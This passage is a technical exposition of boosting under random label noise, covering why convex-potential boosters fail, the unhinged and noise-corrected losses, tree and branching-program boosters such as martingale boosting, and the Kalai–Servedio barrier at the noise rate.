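Nobody appears to have proved that BrownBoost or RobustBoost tolerates random label noise. The theorem about convex potentials does not apply to them, which leaves the question open. Long and Servedio wrote in 2008 that they knew of no rigorous noise-tolerance result for any booster in the potential-function framework. The later papers on RobustBoost and BrownBoost support their claims with experiments.

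If BrownBoost runs out its clock with a target error of 12%, its error on the noisy training labels is at most 12%. At a noise rate of 10%, and with enough data for the base classifiers in use, the formula for noisy error then gives a clean error of at most about 2.5%. A full proof would also need a guarantee that the clock runs out. Boost-by-Majority has this guarantee because it assumes a weak learner that finds an edge of g under every weighting. With flipped labels, no weak learner can do this, because some weightings put half of the weight on the wrong label of an email and half on the right one.

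Freund notes that finding the weighted vote with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard when no vote is perfect, so a general guarantee for all kinds of noise is unlikely. Random flips are a much milder case, so a proof for them may still be possible. But it would have to account for runs like one in the 2014 experiments, where BrownBoost's clock stalled at 0.30 and its clean error was 14%, even though its target of 12% was above the 10% noise rate.

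## Whether convexity is the cause of the failure

Besides convexity, Long and Servedio's theorem assumes that the potential tends to zero as the margin grows and that the classifier is a weighted vote over a fixed set of base classifiers. If a convex loss can succeed when one of these assumptions is dropped, convexity alone is not the cause of the failure. Yet researchers often cite the theorem as proof that convex losses fail under label noise. Mansour and colleagues collected dozens of such citations, including one stating that no convex loss is robust to label noise.

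### The unhinged loss

Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, gave up the requirement that the potential tend to zero. Their unhinged loss is the straight line φ(z) = 1 − z, which is the hinge loss without its floor at zero. If an example has a margin of z under its true label, it costs 1 − z when the label is correct and 1 + z when the label is flipped. The average is

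(1 − η)(1 − z) + η(1 + z) = 1 − (1 − 2η)z.

Label noise makes a linear loss less steep but does not change which vote has the lowest total loss. Because the slope is constant, nine clean copies of an example always outweigh one flipped copy. Van Rooyen and colleagues also proved that linear losses are the only convex losses with this property.

The loss keeps falling as the vote grows, so the Euclidean length of the weight vector is limited. The best vote then gives each base classifier h a weight proportional to the average of y·h(x) over the original data.

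On the four points, the vote weights are proportional to the sum of the points, (1 + 3γ, 3γ). The vote is 1 + 3γ on the large-margin example, γ on each penalizer and γ + 18γ² on the puller. These votes are positive for every γ, and 10% noise only multiplies them by 0.8. Van Rooyen and colleagues found no errors at noise rates up to 40% in 125 trials with 800 training examples each.

### Robust but inaccurate

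A loss can be robust in this sense and still classify badly, because robustness only means that noise does not make the result worse. Long and Servedio made this point in their 2021 reply with an example that has three distinct points, all labeled +1:

- (1, 0), with a quarter of the weight
- (γ, √(1 − γ²)), with a quarter of the weight
- (γ, −2γ), with half of the weight

A vote that uses only h₁ classifies all three points correctly, so AdaBoost would learn the clean data perfectly. For γ = 0.05, the unhinged loss gives vote weights proportional to (0.288, 0.200). The vote on the third point is 0.05 × 0.288 − 0.1 × 0.200, which is negative, so half of the data is misclassified without any noise. The same happens for every γ below 0.0901. Increasing the margin lowers the unhinged loss as much on a correctly classified example as on a misclassified one, so the second point pulls the vote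 too far toward h₂.

The 21-feature data gives the same result. The average of y·h(x) is 0.45 for each of the first eleven features and 0.10 for each of the last ten. If the vote weights are proportional to these averages, every penalizer has a margin of 2 × 0.10 − 0.45 = −0.25, so the error is 50% even on clean labels.

Boosting adds a further problem, because under a linear loss the weak learner can return the same base classifier in every round. On the rotated version of the four points, that classifier is h₁, which misclassifies both penalizers. The minimizer under a limit on the Euclidean norm of the weights classifies both correctly, but a booster that adds one classifier at a time never reaches it.

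Squared error is also convex but not a convex potential, and it has a similar weakness. Manwani and Sastry had already proved it robust to uniform label flips, which only rescale its best vote. But on the four points, that vote misclassifies the penalizers whenever γ is below 1/12, with or without noise.

On real data, the unhinged loss can have a lower error than the hinge loss when many labels are flipped, but a higher error when few or none are. On the iris data with 30% of the labels flipped, van Rooyen and colleagues report an error of 2% for the unhinged loss and 17% for the hinge loss. On another data set, the unhinged loss had an error of 19% at noise rates of 0%, 10% and 20%, while the error of the hinge loss rose from 5% to 15% to 21%.

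Van Rooyen and colleagues also proved that a strict enough limit on the Euclidean length of the vote makes any smooth convex potential behave like the unhinged loss. Like Long and Servedio's limit on the total vote, it keeps the margins so small that the potential is nearly a straight line over their range. With such a limit, LogitBoost's potential is robust to random flips, but it also fails on clean data where the unhinged loss does.

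### Correcting a loss for the noise

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, cancel the flips while keeping an ordinary loss. They replace φ(z) with

[(1 − η)φ(z) − ηφ(−z)] / (1 − 2η).

Averaged over the random flips, this equals φ(z), the loss under the true label. The method also allows a different noise rate for each class.

For LogitBoost's potential, φ(−z) is φ(z) + z, so the corrected loss is simply

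ln(1 + exp(−z)) − ηz/(1 − 2η).

This loss is still convex, because subtracting a linear term does not affect convexity. But it falls without limit instead of tending to zero, so the theorem does not apply to it. At 10% noise the correction is −0.125z, which adds 0.125 to the weight of every example. The table shows the effect on the large-margin example, with nine clean copies and one flipped copy.

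| Margin of the clean copies | Corrected weight of nine clean copies | Corrected weight of the flipped copy | Net pull, corrected | Net pull, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.63 | 0.63 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 1.12 | 0.07 | −0.93 |

The corrected net pull exactly equals the pull of ten correctly labeled copies. LogitBoost with this correction therefore takes the same steps on the four points with noisy labels as it would on clean data, and it classifies all four correctly. It does so with a convex loss and a linear vote over the same two base classifiers, so the common reading of the theorem is wrong.

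Not every convex loss stays convex after the correction. Natarajan and colleagues show that a convex loss does if its curvature is the same at z and −z, as it is for the logistic loss and squared error. AdaBoost's potential does not meet this condition. At 10% noise, its corrected version is concave for margins above 1.1 and falls exponentially as the margin grows.

The user also has to know the noise rate. If the true rate is η and the user enters a lower rate η′, then on data with the noise in exact proportion, the corrected LogitBoost behaves like the uncorrected one at a noise rate of (η − η′)/(1 − 2η′). Entering 9% when the true rate is 10% leaves an effective noise rate of 1.2%. On the four points, this lowers the margin below which LogitBoost fails from 0.057 to about 0.01, so a good estimate helps a lot but does not remove the problem. If the user enters too high a rate, the loss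 has no lowest point and behaves more and more like the unhinged loss as the vote grows.

Natarajan and colleagues assume in their proofs that the noise rates are known, but tune them by cross-validation in their experiments. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need for noise rates the bottleneck for using such methods in practice. The unhinged loss does not need them because it is its own noise-corrected loss, as *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) points out.

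Small samples cause a different problem. The correction works on average, when clean and flipped copies of similar examples balance each other. If an email resembles no other in the training set, nothing balances it, and its corrected loss keeps falling as the vote agrees more strongly with its label, whether or not the label is correct. If the base classifiers are flexible enough to fit every label, the booster can push the total corrected loss toward minus infinity by memorizing the flipped labels. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that a corrected loss can be negative even when the original is always positive. The corrected logistic loss is also steeper than the original, with a maximum slope of (1 − η)/(1 − 2η). This is 1.125 at 10% noise and 3 at 40%, so chance differences between samples matter more as noise increases.

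Other ways of using the noise rate may work better than the unbiased correction. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) weights the loss for each possible label by the probability that it is the true label, given the observed one, and reports that this does significantly better in practice.

### The same recipe with trees

Mansour and colleagues kept the convex loss and changed the form of the classifier. They start from proper losses, which apply to probability estimates and are lowest when the estimate equals the true probability. LogitBoost's potential comes from one of these. At 10% noise, the right estimate for each of the four points is a 90% chance of the label +1, which also gives the right class. But when γ is just below the cutoff, the best linear vote gives the penalizers an estimate slightly under 50% and so misclassifies them, because a single pair of vote weights cannot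 produce the same estimate at all three distinct points.

Since penalizing the two classes unequally does not prevent the failure, they designed an algorithm called ModaBoost that can build other kinds of classifier. It repeats the following round:

1. Choose a region of the space of examples.
2. Give the weak learner only the training examples in that region, with their current weights, and receive a base classifier.
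3. Choose the vote weight that leaves this classifier with no edge in the region.
4. Update the weights of the examples in the region.

ModaBoost classifies a new example by adding up the votes from every round whose region contains it. If the region is always the whole space, this is an ordinary weighted vote, and ModaBoost fails on the four points as any convex potential booster does. If the region is one leaf of a decision tree, each round splits that leaf and produces a larger tree. If the region is the set of examples that have a certain training example among their nearest neighbors, the result is a nearest-neighbor classifier.

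Trees resist random flips because each leaf makes its own prediction. If a share p of the examples in a leaf are truly positive, the share with positive labels after flips at rate η is η + (1 − 2η)p. A leaf that is 80% positive becomes 74% positive at 10% noise, and the majority class stays the same at any noise rate below one half. Random flips also preserve the ranking of splits under the Gini index, a common measure of how mixed a leaf is, because they multiply the gain from every possible split by (1 − 2η)².

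Mansour and colleagues trained all three kinds of classifier on the noisy four points with four different losses. The trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers reached the best possible probability estimate at every value of γ. The weighted votes failed at small γ, usually after only a few rounds.

### The cost of using trees

Mansour and colleagues also proved how many rounds ModaBoost needs, if the weak learner always finds an edge in the chosen region. Let B be the number of rounds that their bound requires for a weighted vote, which grows as 1/(ε²g²) for a training error of ε and an edge of g. The bounds for the other classifiers depend on B:

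| Classifier | Bound on the number of rounds | If B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | B | 10 |
| Decision tree | exp(B) | 22,000 |
| Alternating decision tree with N branches at each prediction node | N exp(B/N) | 84, for N = 3 |
| Nearest neighbors, where each of m examples is a neighbor of at least K others | mB/K | 2,000, for m = 1,000 and K = 5 |

(An alternating decision tree adds up predictions along several paths at once, so it is partway between a tree and a vote.)

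The bound for trees is exponential because each round improves only one leaf. When the tree has t leaves, improving the best one may give as little as 1/t of the possible progress. The total progress after T rounds is then about 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, which grows like ln T, and this total must reach B.

Realistic values of B are much larger than 10. With the logistic loss, an edge of 0.1 and a target training error of 10%, B is about 3,500, so the bound for a tree has more than 1,500 digits. This is a worst-case bound, and trees usually need far fewer splits, but the proof gives little assurance that boosting a single tree is efficient. Branching programs, which merge some of the leaves, reduce the bound to a power of B.

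### How much the four points prove

The four points are an easy test for a tree, because always predicting +1 classifies all of them correctly. ModaBoost's tree makes this prediction at its root, before any split. Van Rooyen and colleagues note in a footnote that a weighted vote with a constant term, which the theorem excludes, would solve the example just as easily. The experiment therefore does not show that the tree structure made the difference.

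Replacing a penalizer with its mirror image, the point (−γ, γ) labeled −1, makes the constant rule wrong without helping the linear vote. A tree can still succeed by testing whether x₁ is positive. But this test is a perfect base classifier, and a booster that voted over such tests would also find it. Comparing the tree with the linear vote therefore changes both the base classifiers and the way they are combined.

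The 21-feature data is a better test, since about half of its labels are −1 and a constant rule is right only half the time. Mansour and colleagues did not report results on it. A tree can classify it perfectly in two stages:

1. It reads features 1 to 7. If they all agree, the example is a large-margin example or a puller, and their common value is the label. In a penalizer, at most six of the first eleven features agree.
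2. If they disagree, it reads features 12 onward until five have the same value, which is the label of the penalizer.

The second stage alone takes 252 leaves, and the tree needs a separate copy at each of the 12 places where the first stage can find a disagreement. That is about 3,000 leaves for a data set of 4,000 examples. A smaller tree may exist, but in a tree of this size, many leaves would hold so few examples that one flipped label could decide the answer. A branching program can share one copy of the second stage, which then needs only 25 tests.

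Nearest neighbors would do worse here than on the four points. A penalizer can have any of 97,020 feature patterns for each label, so nearly all of the 2,000 penalizers in the data are distinct. A one-nearest-neighbor classifier therefore returns the flipped label for about 10% of the penalizers it trained on. The guarantee for ModaBoost avoids this problem by assuming that the training data covers the whole domain, with the noise in exact proportion at every point.

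### Why consistency proofs do not conflict with the theorem

Bartlett and Traskin's proof that AdaBoost is consistent assumes a richer set of classifiers than the theorem allows. Van Rooyen and colleagues give a general argument for why richness helps. If the vote can take any value at each x, minimizing a convex potential gives the more common label at every x. Random flips at a rate below one half do not change which label is more common, so the classifier is the same with or without noise.

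Long and Servedio explain the difference in terms of confidence. An unrestricted vote can lower its confidence on every example equally, so that all flipped labels incur the same loss. It therefore doesn't have to choose between many errors with small losses and a few with large ones.

Ordinary base classifiers can give a booster this freedom. According to Mazuelas and Álvarez, votes over trees with d + 1 leaves can approximate any measurable function of d features. Trees with three leaves are therefore enough for the four points, which have two coordinates. But consistency guarantees apply only with unlimited data, and van Rooyen and colleagues point out that a richer set of classifiers needs more data. With a limited sample, a richer set can also fit the flipped labels.

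### Is the linear vote the cause?

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) conclude in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, the published version of their paper, that the linear model is the source of the failure and that "losses or algorithms are neither to blame". This conclusion is too strong, because the corrected logistic loss succeeds on the four points with the same linear vote, and BrownBoost, whose potential is not convex, does well on the 21-feature data with the same 21 features. The failure needs a potential that is convex and tends to zero, combined with a limited linear vote, and changing any one of these three conditions can prevent it.

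The full text of their paper is more cautious than the abstract. It says that blaming only the model would also be a mistake, and that people who prefer linear classifiers, for instance because they are easy to interpret, may have to give up convexity.

No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared since 2023. The closest thing to a later response is RMBoost, a method by Mazuelas and Álvarez that keeps both a linear vote and a convex optimization problem. It limits the size of each vote to ½ and maximizes the average margin minus a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute vote weights. Their main guarantee is that uniform random label flips do not affect its error when there is enough data. In tests on eight data sets with 10% noise, RMBoost had a lower error than AdaBoost on six, tied on one and did worse on one. The differences were at most five percentage points, and the standard deviations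 were mostly between two and five.

This guarantee does not rule out errors that RMBoost would also make on clean data. On the four points with γ = 0.07 and no penalty, its best vote weights are 0.5 and 1.33. The vote reaches the limit of ½ on the large-margin example and the puller but is −0.06 on the penalizers, so RMBoost misclassifies half of the data with or without noise. The penalty prevents this at first, because h₂ improves the average margin too little to offset it. But the default λ is 1/√n for n training examples, so at 10% noise it becomes too small once n passes about 570, and RMBoost then misclassifies the penalizers. Mazuelas and Álvarez also prove that RMBoost can approach the best possible error, but only if some vote over the base classifiers comes close to the best rule with nearly full confidence on every example, which no vote over the two coordinates can do.

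## Branching-program boosters that tolerate random label noise

Unlike BrownBoost and RobustBoost, one family of boosters has been proven to tolerate random label noise at any rate below one half. These boosters build a branching program, a graph in which each node holds a base classifier and sends an example left or right according to the classifier's prediction. Paths that split can later merge. An example's position depends on the predictions made about it, so its own label, which may be wrong, has only a limited effect on its weight.

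In a branching program, randomly flipping an example's label does not change which node it reaches, so the noise rate at every node is still η. For example, ten copies of an easy spam email, one of them mislabeled, all receive the same predictions and reach the same node, where one label in ten is wrong.

### Splitting a leaf

Yishay Mansour and David McAllester published a branching-program booster for clean labels in 2002. *Boosting in the presence of noise* (Kalai and Servedio, 2005) presents a slightly different version, then adapts it to noisy labels.

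The program starts as a single leaf that contains all the examples. Every leaf predicts whichever label is more common among its examples. If a share p of them are positive, the leaf's error is the smaller of p and 1 − p, and its uncertainty is

2√(p(1 − p)).

The uncertainty of a leaf is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of its examples that are positive. This is 1 for an evenly mixed leaf and 0 for a pure one. The program's uncertainty is the average over its leaves, weighted by the number of examples in each. The program's error is at most half its uncertainty, because the smaller of p and 1 − p is never more than √(p(1 − p)). The formula also links the method to AdaBoost, since it gives the lowest average exponential potential that a single vote can achieve on the leaf's examples.

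The booster reduces uncertainty by replacing a leaf with a base classifier and two new leaves. Before calling the weak learner, it reweights the examples in the leaf so that the positives and negatives each have half of the total weight, which leaves a constant rule with no edge. Without this balancing, if 80% of the examples were positive, the weak learner could return the rule "always answer +1", which has an edge of 0.3 but sends every example to the same new leaf.

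Suppose that the weak learner returns a base classifier with edge g on the balanced data. Let a be the share of the leaf's positive examples that it classifies as +1, and b the share of the negative examples that it (wrongly) classifies as +1. Its accuracy on the balanced data is (a + 1 − b)/2. This is at least ½ + g, so a − b is at least 2g. After the split, one new leaf has a share pa of the old leaf's examples as positives and (1 − p)b as negatives, and the other has the rest. The combined uncertainty of the two leaves is

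2√(pa(1 − p)b) + 2√(p(1 − a)(1 − p)(1 − b)) = 2√(p(1 − p)) × [√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))].

The factor before the brackets is the old uncertainty. For a fixed difference between a and b, the factor in brackets is largest when a + b = 1. With a = ½ + g and b = ½ − g, it equals √(1 − 4g²), which is at most 1 − 2g². A split with edge g therefore multiplies the leaf's uncertainty by at most 1 − 2g², however unbalanced the leaf was.

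For example, suppose a leaf has 80 positive and 20 negative examples, and a base classifier is right on 60% of each class. One new leaf gets 48 positives and 8 negatives, and the other gets 32 and 12. The uncertainty falls 2%, from 0.800 to 0.784, as the lemma requires for g = 0.1. But both new leaves are still mostly positive, so the program makes the same 20 mistakes as before. This is why the booster tracks uncertainty instead of counting mistakes.

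### Merging leaves

As in ModaBoost's trees, each split improves only one leaf, so with L leaves the best split is only guaranteed to multiply the total uncertainty by 1 − 2g²/L. The Mansour–McAllester booster keeps L small by merging leaves that have become similar. It repeats the following round until the error is low enough:

1. Balance the examples in each leaf and ask the weak learner for a split.
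2. Make the one split that reduces the total uncertainty most.
3. Merge the two leaves whose merger increases the uncertainty least. Continue merging as long as the mergers together undo less than half of what the split gained.

Merging similar leaves increases uncertainty very little. If two leaves of equal size are 70% and 72% positive, merging them raises their average uncertainty by about 0.0003, while splitting one of them with an edge of 0.1 lowers that leaf's uncertainty by about 0.018.

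Kalai and Servedio prove that the number of leaves never needs to exceed (72/g²) ln(2/(εg²)) for a target error of ε, because with that many leaves, two must be similar enough to merge with little loss. The total number of splits and mergers is then at most (144/g⁴) ln(2/(εg²)) ln(1/(2ε)), or about 56 million for an edge of 0.1 and a target error of 1%. This worst-case bound is probably loose.

### What Kalai and Servedio changed for noisy labels

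When labels are flipped at rate η, the booster measures the share of positive labels in a leaf, p′ = η + (1 − 2η)p, and solves for p, the true share of positive examples. If the user does not know η, the booster can try increasing values until one gives a sufficiently accurate program.

Balancing the data is harder. Suppose 1,000 examples reach a leaf, 300 of them are really positive, and 10% of the labels in each class are flipped. The label is +1 on 340 examples, 70 of which are really negative, and −1 on 660, 30 of which are really positive. The booster discards a random two-thirds of the examples labeled −1. This leaves 280 examples that are really positive and 280 that are really negative, although the booster doesn't know which are which. But now 25% of the negatives have the wrong label, compared with under 4% of the positives, and a weak learner that tolerates uniform flips may not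 tolerate unequal noise rates. The booster therefore changes about 18% of the +1 labels, chosen at random, to −1. Most of the labels it changes were correct, but afterward both classes have a noise rate of about 21%.

This adds more noise when the leaf is more lopsided. The table shows the effect at an original noise rate of 10%. The last column gives how much data the weak learner needs to measure an edge, relative to what it needs with clean labels.

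| True share of the rarer class | Weight of a rarer label relative to a common one | Noise rate after balancing | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10% | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 3 | 21% | 2.9 times |
| 20% | 7 | 31% | 6.8 times |
| 15% | 15 | 39% | 19 times |
| 12.5% | 31 | 44% | 64 times |

When the rarer class makes up only 10% of the leaf, the same as the noise rate, half of the examples with its label are there because noise flipped them, and balancing becomes impossible. Kalai and Servedio therefore stop splitting or merging a leaf once the rarer class falls below η + τ/2, where τ is a shortfall that the user chooses. The last row of the table shows this threshold for τ = 5%. These leaves already have an error below η + τ/2. The argument about uncertainty brings the other leaves' contribution to the error below τ/2. The program's clean error is then at most η + τ, and the running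 time is polynomial in 1/g, 1/τ and 1/(1 − 2η).

This meets Long and Servedio's standard for a noise-tolerant booster. It is also close to the best possible in general. Kalai and Servedio proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient booster that treats the weak learner as a black box can guarantee an error below the noise rate.

The weights in the table explain why the method works. A mislabeled example can have up to 31 times the weight of a correctly labeled one, but the ratio depends on the mix of examples in the leaf and does not grow with the number of base classifiers that have disagreed with the label. Kalai and Servedio contrast this with AdaBoost, LogitBoost and Boost-by-Majority, in which a wrong label can give an example exponentially more weight than it would otherwise have.

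### The weak learner must tolerate noise too

The guarantee assumes that the weak learner tolerates random label noise. Given enough data, it must return a base classifier with an edge of g on the true labels, for any weighting of the examples and any noise rate below one half. A weak learner that chooses from a short list of features can do this by picking the feature that agrees with the most labels, since uniform flips do not change the features' ranking. A program that grows full decision trees, such as the one Dietterich used, has no such guarantee, because it can fit the flipped labels.

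This assumption moves part of the difficulty to the weak learner, but it would not make AdaBoost tolerate the noise, because AdaBoost's reweighting makes the noise uneven. The branching program keeps the noise uniform at every node, as the weak learner's tolerance requires.

### Martingale boosting

The Mansour–McAllester program can take almost any shape. Long and Servedio (2005), in *Martingale Boosting*, proposed a more regular program with a simpler proof. It is a triangular grid with one node in the top row, two in the next, and so on, and each node has its own base classifier. An example starts at the top and moves down one row at a time, to the right if the classifier at its node predicts +1 and to the left if it predicts −1. After T rows, its position in the row is the number of +1 predictions it has received. The program outputs +1 if at least half of the T predictions were +1.

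The final answer is therefore a simple majority vote, but the base classifiers that vote can differ from one example to the next. Freund's Boost-by-Majority can be drawn as the same grid, except that it uses one base classifier per row.

Suppose for now that each base classifier is right with probability at least ½ + g on the positive examples that reach its node, and also on the negative ones. A random positive example then takes a random walk that drifts to the right, and a random negative example drifts to the left. After T steps, a positive example has received at least T/2 + gT predictions of +1 on average. To end up on the wrong side, it must fall short of this average by gT. After subtracting the guaranteed drift, the position becomes a submartingale, a random sequence that does not fall on average. Azuma's inequality, a standard result about such sequences, limits the probability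 of a shortfall of s after T steps of size at most 1 to exp(−s²/(2T)). Setting s = gT gives an error of at most

exp(−g²T/2).

For an edge of 0.1 and an error of 1%, the inequality requires g²T/2 to be at least ln 100, or 4.6, so the grid needs 922 rows. It has T(T + 1)/2 nodes, or about 425,000 base classifiers, although each example passes through only 922 of them. The inequality is not tight. If every step goes the right way with probability exactly 0.6, about 130 rows and 8,500 classifiers are enough.

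An ordinary weak learner guarantees an edge only on average over both classes. Even on balanced data, it could return a classifier that is correct on every positive example but only 20% of the negatives, which has an edge of 0.1. Negative examples would then usually move to the right, which is the wrong direction for them. Long and Servedio correct this by balancing the predictions too. This classifier answers +1 on 90% of the balanced data, so the program randomly changes 44% of its +1 answers to −1. Each class then moves in the correct direction about 55.6% of the time. At worst, the correction halves the edge, which weakens the bound to exp(−g²T/8) and raises the number of rows needed for the same target to 3,685. In practice the loss may be smaller, because a weak learner that tests whether a feature exceeds a threshold can often move the threshold until the errors are balanced.

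For noisy labels, Long and Servedio use Kalai and Servedio's balancing procedure at each node and stop in two cases. If hardly any examples reach a node, the program gives it an arbitrary answer. If the rarer class makes up less than η + τ/3 of the examples there, the node answers with the more common class. With T = 8 ln(3/τ)/g² rows, the clean error has three sources:

- Nodes that few examples reach add at most τ/3.
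- Nodes where one class dominates add at most η + τ/3.
- Examples that reach the bottom row on the wrong side add at most τ/3.

The total is η + τ, the same guarantee as before. At 10% noise with an edge of 0.1 and τ = 5%, the proof requires 3,276 rows for a clean error of at most 15%. Long and Servedio tried and failed to prove a similar guarantee for Boost-by-Majority, and they suggest that a separate classifier at each node is important for tolerating noise.

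### Why the four points are easy

Both noise-tolerant boosters classify the four points correctly without calling the weak learner. Every true label is +1, so they stop at the starting node and output +1, as ModaBoost's tree does. This holds for any γ, any rotation and any noise rate below one half.

Mirroring one penalizer makes a quarter of the data negative, so at 10% noise both boosters have to split the first node. One split on the sign of x₁ makes every node pure, and the boosters stop. The flipped copy of the large-margin example counts as just one wrong label, however large its margin.

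The 21-feature data would be a more demanding test. A grid with 21 rows and 231 nodes can represent the perfect classifier, an equal vote of the features, by using a different feature in each row. But the boosters choose the classifier at each node separately, and the proof for martingale boosting requires many more rows. Under every weighting, some feature has an edge of at least 1/42, and with that edge the proof requires about 58,000 rows at τ = 5%. Nobody seems to have published a test of either booster on this data.

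### The cost in classifiers and data

The table compares the bounds for clean labels, an edge of 0.1 and a target error of 1%.

| Booster | Rounds | Base classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 230 | 230 |
| Martingale boosting, edge on each class | 922 | 425,000 |
| Martingale boosting, ordinary weak learner | 3,685 | 6.8 million |
| Mansour–McAllester | 28 million splits | 28 million |

As the edge g shrinks, the number of base classifiers grows roughly as 1/g² for AdaBoost and as 1/g⁴ for the other two.

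The extra data that branching programs need may matter more. AdaBoost trains every base classifier on the whole training set, while a branching program trains each one only on the examples that reach its node. Suppose that 1,000 examples, half of them positive, move through a martingale grid and each step is right 60% of the time. By row 100, most of the examples are in nodes where one class dominates, and the middle node has only about ten, five from each class. With ten examples, chance alone typically shifts a classifier's measured accuracy by about 16 percentage points, so the weak learner cannot reliably find an edge of 0.1, and flipped labels make this worse.

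The noise guarantees assume that the booster can draw as many fresh examples as it needs, which avoids the problem. Fresh examples also keep the noise uniform. If a booster reuses one training set, it has already fitted the classifiers in the upper rows to that set's labels, so a flipped label can influence the path its example takes.

### The adaptive version and later work

Martingale boosting also makes poor use of good base classifiers. A classifier with an edge of 0.4 moves an example one step, the same as a classifier with an edge of 0.01. With edges g₁, …, g_T, the error bound is exp(−(g₁ + … + g_T)²/(2T)), whereas AdaBoost's is exp(−2(g₁² + … + g_T²)). The difference can be large when edges shrink as boosting goes on, as they usually do. Suppose the edge in round t is 0.5/√t, which falls from 0.5 in the first round to 0.05 in the hundredth. AdaBoost's bound reaches 1% after about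 5,600 rounds, but the bound for martingale boosting never falls below 60%.

Long and Servedio, in *Adaptive Martingale Boosting* (2008), fixed this by making the step size proportional to the edge. Steps of different sizes could lead every path to a different position, doubling the number of nodes with each row. To prevent this, the program places nodes only at regular intervals and sends each example to one of the two nearest, at random, so that its average position is correct. It also stops training at nodes far from the center, where the answer is unlikely to change. For classifiers with an edge on each class, the error bound becomes exp(−½(g₁² + … + g_T²)), which has the same form as AdaBoost's. The number of nodes grows roughly as 1/g³ instead of 1/g⁴. The step size in a row still depends on the smallest edge in that row, so one poor classifier slows progress for every example in the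 row.

The adaptive version also tolerates random noise, by the same balancing procedure, though Long and Servedio omit the details of that proof and report no experiments. In the 2008 version of the original paper, they wrote that they were implementing martingale boosting to test it on real data, but no results seem to have followed. Mansour and colleagues left branching programs out of their experiments on the four points. Columbia Technology Ventures, the technology-transfer office of Servedio's university, lists martingale boosting among its inventions. There is little other sign of practical use, and the popular boosting programs all add up trees.

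The design has had more influence on theory. In 2004, Kalai extended the branching-program analysis to estimating the probability that an example's label is positive, when that probability varies from example to example. *Boosting in the presence of noise* describes an application of this extension to generalized additive models, which are common in statistics. *Omnipredictors* (2021) connects the same family of boosters to multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to be accurate within many overlapping groups as well as overall. It proves that when these boosters stop, the groups of examples at their leaves approximately meet this requirement.

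## How accurate boosting can become under random, bounded and adversarial label noise

Branching-program boosters bring the clean error down to about the noise rate η. Kalai and Servedio proved that no efficient booster can do better if it can only call the weak learner and use the base classifiers it returns, even though under random flips a perfect rule exists and still has the lowest noisy error. Their proof assumes, like most of modern cryptography, the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

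### Why boosting can stall at the noise rate

Suppose 10% of emails are spam and random noise flips 20% of the labels. For 1,000 emails, the booster receives the following labels.

| True class | Labeled spam | Labeled legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 spam emails | 80 | 20 |
| 900 legitimate emails | 180 | 720 |

Only 80 of the 260 emails labeled spam (31%) are really spam, and under 3% of those labeled legitimate are. No matter how the booster picks emails for the weak learner, at most about 31% of them will be spam. The rule "always legitimate" is then right at least 69% of the time, which is an edge of 0.19. A weak learner that only has to achieve an edge of 0.1 can therefore return this rule in every round. The booster then learns nothing, and its clean error stays at 10%.

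The same thing happens when 19% of emails are spam and 48% of those labeled spam really are. The trivial rule has an error of 19%, and a weak learner with a guaranteed edge of 0.01 can still return that rule. Balancing works again once the share of spam exceeds the noise rate η, so the barrier is at η.

A booster might try to get around this by concentrating on a few emails. If it puts half the weight on each of two emails and one is spam, the training set is balanced. Kalai and Servedio designed a weak learner that defeats this trick. It records the majority label of every email that appears many times in its sample, which the booster could have done itself, and answers "legitimate" on all others. It returns a useful rule only if its sample contains many different spam emails. In the example, about 36% of a large sample would have to be spam, and a booster limited to 31% has almost no chance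 of reaching that.

The proof must also prevent the booster from learning the true rule without the weak learner, so it takes the rule from a family of pseudorandom functions, which no efficient algorithm can tell apart from random ones. The rule is built into the weak learner but is not available to the booster.

The barrier applies only to efficient boosters. With unlimited time, a booster could try every possible set of flipped labels and run an ordinary booster on each corrected data set. The proof also relies on a weak learner that is as unhelpful as its guarantee allows, and real weak learners may do better.

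### Learners whose answers must correlate with the truth

A rule can meet the usual weak-learning requirement even if its answers are negatively correlated with the truth. Suppose that an email is spam exactly when it contains three particular phrases, and that each phrase independently appears in half of all emails. One email in eight is then spam. A rule that marks an email as spam only when it contains none of the phrases is wrong on a quarter of all emails, so it has an edge of 0.25, even though it misses every spam email.

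Kalai and Servedio therefore define an "okay learner" using a rule's balanced error, which is the average of its error rates on the positive and negative examples. An okay learner receives noisy examples, however lopsided the classes are, and returns a rule with a balanced error of at most ½ − g. Any constant rule has a balanced error of exactly 50%, and the strange spam rule has one of 57%, so neither qualifies. Equivalently, the covariance between the rule's answers and the true labels must be at least 2g times the variance of the true labels.

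With an okay learner, the branching-program booster no longer needs to balance the data at each leaf, so leaves where one class is rare are no longer an obstacle. The argument about uncertainty holds as it does for clean labels, because it depends only on the difference between how often the rule answers +1 on positive examples and on negative ones. Kalai and Servedio proved that this booster reaches any clean error above zero in time polynomial in 1/g, 1/(1 − 2η) and one over the target error.

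On clean data, a weak learner and an okay learner are interchangeable, since running a weak learner on balanced data produces an okay one. An okay learner can still serve as a weak learner when the data is noisy, but the barrier shows that a weak learner can't in general be converted into an okay one.

A weak learner that searches a short list of features is easy to turn into an okay learner if some feature has an edge on balanced clean data, as boosting normally assumes. The learner can choose the feature with the highest covariance with the label instead of the one with the fewest disagreements. Random flips multiply each covariance by 1 − 2η, so they do not change which feature has the highest covariance, even when one class is rare. In practice, the barrier matters mostly when the user cannot modify the weak learner.

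According to Kalai and Servedio, a result by Javed Aslam and Scott Decatur seems to imply that boosting can also reach any accuracy despite the noise if the learners use only the kind of averages that Kearns studied and no unlabeled examples. The unhelpful learner in the proof of the barrier uses unlabeled examples to find the emails that repeat.

### Four models of noise

Random flips are the mildest of four standard models.

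| Model | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Every label flips with the same probability η | A software fault flips one label in ten, whatever the email says |
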